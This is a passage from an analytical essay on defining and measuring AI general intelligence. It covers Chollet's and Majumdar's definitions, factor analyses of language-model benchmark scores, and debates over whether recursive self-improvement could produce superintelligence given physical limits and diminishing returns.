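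They propose to measure this kind of intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. But one system may learn languages faster while another learns games faster, so to get a single number we would have to decide how much weight to give each task. They count only tasks with "utility", leave utility undefined, and regard its exact definition as largely irrelevant to their argument. But that definition would supply the weights.

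### Skill or the ability to acquire it?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet had already argued that we should measure learning instead of skill. Programmers can make a program good at chess by writing in the necessary knowledge or training it on an enormous number of games, so its skill reflects their effort and is weak evidence of its intelligence. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the tasks are from anything it has met before. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases this as the speed of learning divided by the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

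Chollet would call a program that reaches the standard of a good club player after a hundred games more intelligent than one that needs ten million, assuming that both started with the same knowledge. His measure can disagree with the speed-based one that Goldfeder and colleagues propose, although they describe their definition as close to his. If one system has trained on a billion card games and learns a new card game in an hour, while another has never seen a card game and takes three hours, the first would score higher on speed. Chollet's measure would probably favour the second, because it started with so much less experience.

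Chollet states that a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a particular scope of tasks. For general AI, he recommends the human scope, with humans as the benchmark and similar starting knowledge for both. He therefore offers a single score for each scope and doesn't claim that one score fits all minds. His formula uses algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from, so the choice of reference machine presumably matters here too.

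Others doubt that Chollet's definition captures the whole concept. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, is favourable to the definition, but one of its speakers doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

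Chollet's measure also deliberately discounts skill that took a lot of experience to acquire. An AI that read everything ever written and became better than any human at chemistry, persuasion and programming might score poorly because it needed so much experience, but it would still concern people who worry about superintelligence. Learning efficiency matters to them mainly when a system faces a problem that its training didn't prepare it for.

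### Intelligence relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar tries to make this dependence on tasks explicit. He treats "this system is AGI" as an incomplete sentence, a bit like "this town is nearer". To complete it, we have to specify a family of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and limits on computing power, time and other resources. A system is then AGI if it succeeds on most tasks, learns new ones within those limits, benefits from earlier experience, combines its skills and copes with small changes. It must also meet further conditions, including using tools well and judging accurately how likely it is to succeed.

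The first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof uses one mix made up entirely of a task the system does well and another made up entirely of a task it does badly. A related result is that the highest average score a system is guaranteed across all possible mixes is its score on its worst task. Both results are correct but unsurprising. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify the tasks are undefined rather than false.

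Once we specify the tasks, their frequencies and the budget, a system's average score is a single number, and we can rank any two systems by it. Fuel economy is similarly meaningful even though it depends on the mix of city and motorway driving. Someone who says that a machine is more intelligent than humans still needs to give at least a rough idea of the tasks.

Majumdar's summary overstates other results in the paper. It claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the theorem only covers changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose a system may fail on up to 5 per cent of tasks and fails on 1 per cent. If we replace 2 per cent of the mix with the hardest tasks available, it fails on at most 3 per cent and still meets the condition for breadth. The theorem on robustness has a similar gap, because its proof works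 only if no failures are allowed.

Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is AGI from its description. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs. The argument looks doubtful when the budget limits running time and there are finitely many tasks, since we could in principle run the system on all of them. Majumdar infers that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an AI certifying that its successor is AGI, but few versions of the idea rely on that. Good's argument needs only machines that design better machines, and they could test their designs, as engineers do now.

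## Do the measured abilities of AI systems rise together?

One AI system is much more likely to beat another at everything if AI systems' abilities tend to rise together. We can check this because researchers give the same models many different tests. Psychologists have asked the same question about people for more than a century, and most of the methods come from them.

### What a general factor is

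In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, "general intelligence" or g, explained this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between two cognitive tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help predict the other at all.

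To look for a general factor, a researcher makes a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each test, then rescales the columns to have the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation between test takers. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis is a similar method that sets aside the part of each test's variation that the other tests don't share.

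If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For twelve tests, that is 54 per cent when r is 0.5 and 8 per cent when r is 0. In studies of people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

Correlations of this size also make dominance far more common than it would be if the tests were unrelated. If scores on twenty tests follow bell curves and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, then in nearly 10 per cent of random pairs of test takers, one beats the other on all twenty.

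However, these methods only describe differences between test takers. If every model fails a test completely, the scores don't vary and the test drops out of the analysis, however important the ability it measures. Finding a general factor also doesn't show how able the test takers are. Gignac and another colleague have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the pattern of correlations instead of human-level performance. By that definition, a population of very weak chatbots could have artificial general intelligence.

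### One factor or three?

Several researchers have applied these methods to large language models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found several factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one strong general factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed its own collection of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The latest of these analyses is Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

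| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | A first component with about half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90%, or 77% after allowing for release date |

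The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first component must account for at least 20 per cent of the variation with five tests but could account for less than 4 per cent with 27.

The one-factor and three-factor results also disagree less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues interpret their factors as comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", the ability to predict the next piece of a text. The correlations between them are all positive, from 0.22 to 0.51. Psychologists find a similar pattern in people, with broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge underneath g. The language modelling factor depends largely on four tests of next-word prediction, a kind of test that Ilić and Gignac didn't use. The three-factor solution was also based on only 29 models and fitted the data rather poorly. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation, such conflicting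 results arise because researchers haven't met the preconditions for this kind of analysis, including a broad enough set of tests.

Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. The published version of their study uses March 2024 scores from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and excludes near-copies. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. If twenty tests all correlated at that level, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all of them about 28 per cent of the time. Leading models from the same month are much closer in ability than two random ones, so it should be more common for each to win some of the tests.

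Ilić and Gignac's result has weaknesses too. A statistical model with one factor fitted badly. They got a good fit only after adding a second factor for reading and knowledge and allowing for extra similarity between three pairs of tests. Random error also weakens the correlations less in machines than in people, because machine tests are long and machines don't get tired. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, so the researchers declined to call their factor general intelligence.

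Other researchers have found the same pattern with different tests. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports one significant factor across eight sets of Danish tasks, and close to one factor in collections of Scandinavian and English tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

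Krakauer thinks the factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later models. The last group includes the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Models from a narrow time window are also more alike, so small differences in specialisation account for more of the variation. When Krakauer pooled 22 models from all periods, the first component still explained 93 per cent.

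He also reports that most tests correlate negatively with each other once the first component is removed, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialisation. But removing a component that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and his averaged −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They were 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and code writing.

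### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single capability score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where:

- C is the capability of model m.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b.
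- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps every score between 0 and 100 per cent.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the difficulty and α are both 2, a model with a capability of 1.5 scores about 27 per cent and one with 2.5 scores about 73 per cent. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced these scores. This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

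The formula gives the more capable of two models the higher score on every benchmark, so a single ranking is built into the index. The evidence that abilities rise together is how well this assumption fits the scores. The formula explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. It was fitted to these same scores, so it would presumably predict new ones somewhat less well.

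Stronger evidence comes from time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models with known time horizons, and kept the rest for checking. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62 per cent.

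The prediction errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, the Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Epoch AI's component analysis found the same pattern. Models score high on its weaker second component if they carry out long computer tasks well but are poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest scorers are all versions of Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe a model's capabilities.

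The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with other models scored relative to them. Epoch AI says that the scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. It therefore also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

Epoch AI also says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property, because each measures something related to capability but not identical to it. If he is right, we may be able to say that one model is better than another but not how much better. This matters for superintelligence because Bostrom's definition requires a large margin over humans.

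### Jagged profiles

So far the test takers have all been AI models, whereas "superintelligence" compares an AI with people. A score that ranks models well can fail to show how an AI compares with people, because the same system exceeds humans at some tasks and fails at others that humans find easy.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) reports a problem with placing people on Epoch AI's scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other. The Lab's researchers therefore gave each test taker four abilities, called fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks done with a computer) and "legacy" question answering.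 This version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that weren't used to fit it.

The researchers estimated that by the end of August 2026 the best models had passed every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. On one set of graduate-level questions, the best model scored 94.6 per cent, experts 81.2 per cent and skilled generalists 22 per cent. In fluid intelligence, the models had probably passed the average person but not experts, whom the researchers expect them to start passing in 2027. In agentic work, the models were about level with a skilled generalist.

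These estimates depend on strong assumptions. The researchers had only 6 per cent of the possible scores. Their method didn't settle on one set of abilities until they required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and made it favour estimates in which each new model improved on its predecessor. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

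People and models can find different parts of the same test hard. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored about 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record but struggled to use the information in front of them, and several scored near zero. Adding a text description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.

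A paper by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), counts an AI as AGI if it is at least as versatile and skilled at mental work as a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence, which arranges abilities in a hierarchy under g, scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each, and averaged the results. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reproduces their scores, in which 100 per cent is the standard for AGI:

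| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |

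The published totals are 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 58 per cent for GPT-5, although the detailed GPT-5 scores average 57. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its scores don't describe current systems, but the comparison shows how uneven progress can be. Seven abilities improved in two years, some of them greatly, and three did not improve. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and a factor analysis would miss a gap like this that both models share.

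Fourati objects to the averaging because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another. He instead uses a range of averages, from the ordinary one to the harmonic mean, which penalises unevenness most. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 each time. Fourati then averages the results over the whole range, which gives a score of 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

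The general idea seems right, since many jobs need several abilities at once and a system that can't remember yesterday's instructions will do those jobs badly. The exact figures mean less, because they depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. A floor of 1 per cent would have given about 39 per cent, although a memory score of 1 per cent rather than 0 makes little practical difference. Fourati himself says that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

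### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Later language models are usually larger and use better methods, so they tend to do better on many benchmarks at once. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15 on spelling and the long jump, the two results would correlate strongly because older children do better at both, even though learning to spell doesn't help them jump.

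Release date isn't the whole explanation. Krakauer got his figure of 77 per cent by comparing each model with the score expected for its date, and models that were ahead on one test still tended to be ahead on the others. Size isn't the whole explanation either. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, explains only about 25 per cent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

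Other causes are harder to remove. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, so models may gain or lack the same knowledge together. Developers also work to improve on all the popular benchmarks. The tests resemble one another too, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection is biased towards mathematics and reasoning. Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Some treat g as a real capacity that causes good performance, while others think the correlations arise because every test draws on some of the same smaller skills.

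The evidence therefore supports using a single number to summarize the abilities of today's language models, but it doesn't show that every mind can be placed on one scale. It counts against Kelly's picture of intelligence as a set of trade-offs, because better models have mostly been better at nearly everything we test. There are exceptions, such as Burnell and colleagues' finding that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text.

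Whether AI abilities will keep rising together depends on why they have done so until now. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

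One way to find out is to give models an unusual test that developers haven't prepared them for and see whether the generally better models do better on it. The neuropsychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used are a step in that direction, and scores on them rise with scores on standard benchmarks. But these tests are famous, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the training data included.

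In a contingent world, companies could still build a system that beats humans at nearly everything by paying for one improvement after another. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion would be weakened more, because it depends on the abilities we care about rising with the ability to design better AI. In such a world, a system that kept getting better at programming would improve little at anything else unless it also did the separate work each other ability requires.

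## Does superintelligence require intelligence to grow without limit?

Superintelligence requires AI abilities to grow far beyond the human level, but not without limit. Some critics dismiss the idea because abilities can't keep rising forever, but the limit could still be far above the human level. An airliner flies more than a hundred times faster than people walk, although nothing can travel faster than light.

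The definitions require intelligence to far exceed the human level, but not to grow without limit. Bostrom requires a large margin over humans, and Chalmers requires a gap as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent person, which is enormous but finite. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a more detailed threshold. A superintelligence must at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must work about ten times faster. The paper specifies a date because better technology keeps making people more capable, and because experts with unlimited time and tools could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

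Some accounts of an intelligence explosion rely on unlimited growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. This happens under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Thorstad describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and would become infinite a few days later. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for any speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require unlimited growth.

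A simplified example shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research, and each doubling of its software's efficiency lets it run twice as many of them on the same chips. Each doubling takes more work than the last because the company makes the easy improvements first. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, it arrives sooner, and if it takes more than twice as much, it arrives later.

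| Doubling | AI researchers | Time if work grows 1.6-fold | Time if work grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 unit | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 2 units | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Third | 4 units | 3.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Fourth | 8 units | 3.1 months | 11.7 months |

In the faster case, each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 months. That isn't believable, because the later ones would take less than a second. But the software would already be about 4,000 times as efficient after 28 months, and people worried about this progress would have nearly as much reason to worry if it stopped then.

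Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that super-exponential progress would probably end once developers can't shorten the time between generations any further, which makes growth to infinity less likely. According to Chan and colleagues, training a large model can currently take three months or more. The example allows less time than that for each doubling from the fifth onwards. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

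Thorstad compares intelligence with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model extrapolated from past growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. That is a good reason to distrust projections to infinity, but it has still grown about fivefold since 1900.

### Physical and mathematical limits

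Genewein and colleagues list limits that would constrain any superintelligence. Physics limits how fast signals can travel (the speed of light), how little energy it takes to erase information (Landauer's principle), how fast computation can run (Bremermann's limit), and how much information a finite space with finite energy can hold (the Bekenstein bound). Physical processes also take time, so if an experiment on a living organism takes a month and nobody can simulate it accurately, even a more intelligent experimenter has to wait. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and measurements are never perfectly precise.

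Other limits come from mathematics. No program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. Many practical problems, such as finding the best possible timetable, also seem to get exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. However, as Genewein and colleagues point out, these limits often describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do far better in practice.

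These limits apply to people too, and some are far above human level. The fastest nerve signals, for example, travel at about 100 metres per second, roughly a three-millionth of the speed of light. The limits support the critics only if they lie just above what people can already do in many domains. Genewein and colleagues concede that they can't determine from their list whether, for example, a superintelligence could cure ageing.

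Chaos is a better source of nearby limits. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified, frictionless game of pinball. Three round disks form a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. The rules are simple geometry.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d. The ball then hits a slightly different part of the disk, where the surface is tilted differently by an angle of at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. Reflection doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, the error has grown to at least 2L/R times d. AI Impacts uses a radius of 2 centimetres and a gap of 5 centimetres, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

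$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0 = 5^N d_0$$

Here d₀ is the starting error and N is the number of bounces. If the starting error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Predicting each additional bounce requires five times the precision. Someone who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it at the fourth bounce, and a millionfold improvement in precision would gain only eight more bounces. Predicting 24 bounces would require a starting error thousands of times smaller than a proton, which quantum mechanics rules out because fixing the ball's position so precisely would make its speed too uncertain.

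A superintelligence therefore couldn't be vastly better than us at predicting the ball's path, however much computing power it had. But chaos leaves plenty of room for skill at avoiding it, and some people are much better at real pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. The calculation also assumes that nobody touches the ball between bounces. A player who could measure and correct its path after each bounce would only ever need to predict the next one.

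### The case for early diminishing returns

Growth could also stall long before reaching any physical limit. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a cogent concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow rapidly through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, and the remaining fish are deeper and harder to fool. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty drugs that US regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because companies put in vastly more people and money as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad says the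 growing difficulty comes from the problems and not the researchers, so replacing people with machines wouldn't remove it.

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet used science as an example of a system that improves itself, since its discoveries provide better tools for making more discoveries. He argued that science has still advanced at a roughly steady pace, even as the number of researchers has grown exponentially.

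Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If we speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Exponential growth in computing power has led to only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in tasks such as protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which most people would find hard to believe.

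Steady progress was enough to take chess programs far beyond the world champion. Whether that progress counts as linear depends on the scale. On the usual rating scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The chess evidence is a problem for predictions of a sudden explosion in intelligence, but much less so for the claim that machines can greatly exceed humans.

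Thorstad has a stronger case against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. Chalmers supports it by saying that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the advantage was small, given what Turing designed.

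Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because improving an AI's technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. But the concept of superintelligence concerns ability, so only the bottlenecks to building could prevent a superintelligence from existing. If regulators kept a brilliant medical AI out of hospitals, they would limit its power and effects but not its medical ability.

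The need for real-world experience is one such obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practise at that scale. Similarly, new knowledge of medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will rightly restrict.

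The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. It sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from as little experience as humans do, or less. A reader of its blog objected that people may be using abilities that evolution built into them. Learners on motorcycles lean and steer correctly through corners without knowing how they do it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the post, replied that people have learned hundreds of other tasks before they learn to drive, and that an AI with broad experience could benefit similarly. Neither can show how much of the teenager's head start is innate.

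### Can more AI researchers outrun harder problems?

Progress can still accelerate if the number of researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. Genewein and colleagues point out that an eighteenfold increase in researchers, which took the chip industry decades, would be easy if the researchers were programs. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. They add that this only speeds up the thinking, and AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

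Economists summarise this race in a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the table above, r is about 1.5 in the faster case and about 0.75 in the slower one. Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

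Those conditions may not hold. The estimates rest on limited historical data, and r can fall as the field matures. Chan and colleagues also report that an explosion driven by software alone seems impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. It is unclear whether experiments need this, since researchers can sometimes predict from very small tests how a method will work at a large scale.

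Genewein and colleagues raise two further possible obstacles. Improvement may stall if developers can't tell whether one superhuman system is better than another. Current AI may also be confined to human concepts, because it learns mainly from human writing. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern model trained only on texts from before Newton would reason its way to general relativity. If this hypothesized "abstraction barrier" exists, it would limit how far a single AI could surpass us even if computing power kept growing.

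### Do humans already stand near the ceiling?

Diminishing returns would matter much more if the best people were already close to the best possible performance. Alexander argues in the AI Futures Project's reply that there is no reason to think they are. The most talented person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most talented person in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. If all three were near a ceiling, their abilities would be close together.

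The reader objected that the greatest thinkers do cluster near the same level. Aristotle lived when the world had, by the reader's estimate, 50 million people, and Einstein and today's leading thinkers come from populations many times larger, yet they all seem to have roughly similar ability. The reader compared them with athletes, who keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins.

But we would expect something like this even without a ceiling. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million 4.9, the best of 50 million 5.6 and the best of 8 billion 6.4. Multiplying Aristotle's population by 160 therefore adds less than one standard deviation at the top, so the reader's evidence is consistent with either a ceiling or an ordinary bell curve. It would be stronger evidence of a ceiling if talent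 has a longer tail than a bell curve, as Alexander himself says it does.

Another reader suggested that the human pelvis limits the size of a baby's head, and therefore of the brain. The first reader accepted this as a likely explanation and agreed that AI wouldn't face the same restriction. That seems right, so even a real ceiling on human talent would be little evidence of a ceiling for machines. Alexander makes the related point that there is no particular reason evolution would have given us the best possible abilities at modern intellectual work. His argument doesn't show how far those abilities could exceed ours, which presumably differs between fields such as forecasting and chip design.

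Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument misses their point, because they don't believe biology sets the limits of human ability. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, including by using technology. Alexander's villagers differ in intelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about techne. Better tools can raise human techne a long way, but they will raise a machine's too if it can use them.

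### The advantages of being digital

Computers have several advantages that don't depend on any single AI being a better thinker than the best human. According to Genewein and colleagues, an AI can read several books in seconds, think faster on faster chips and have a far larger working memory than a person. It can also move to a better computer. Developers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and similar copies can share what each learns. A company with one good AI engineer can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the chips, without training each one separately as it would have to with people.

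Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence even if no individual system was smarter than we are. This is close to Bostrom's collective and speed superintelligence, and it partly avoids the abstraction barrier. But the other limits remain. A million copies can't make a cell culture grow faster, and copies of the same model may share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much near-identical models can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members with different skills.

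They also mention a possible disadvantage of fast communication, which they attribute to Neil Lawrence. People can only take in and give out information slowly, which forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine that can exchange data very quickly might never need such abstractions, and so might not develop them.

### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI companies already use their own systems to build the next ones, and nearly all the figures on this come from the companies. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also says, based on ratings by its own models, that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Three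 of the paper's many co-authors (Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek) have posts at OpenAI or Anthropic, although most of the others are at universities and independent institutes.

An AI that writes 80 per cent of the code doesn't make research five times faster, because much of that code may be routine and researchers spend time on other things. Chan and colleagues note that models that do well on benchmarks sometimes fail to raise productivity, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. They conclude that the gains haven't reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

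Cunningham and colleagues try to say what that level is. They express it with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it accelerates without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute, if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

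where:

- A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves.
- C is the capability of AI systems.
- The first term is the direct effect of today's efficiency on further improvements. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.
- The second term is the effect that runs through AI itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

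Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up improvements by 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so progress slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the 0.5 would become 1, the total would be 1.2, and progress would accelerate by itself.

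From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is 9 per cent, based on how much engineers reportedly benefit from AI. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at that rate, compared with about four times at the threshold. They describe the uncertainty as vast, but say the gain has been increasing recently, so the condition could be met soon.

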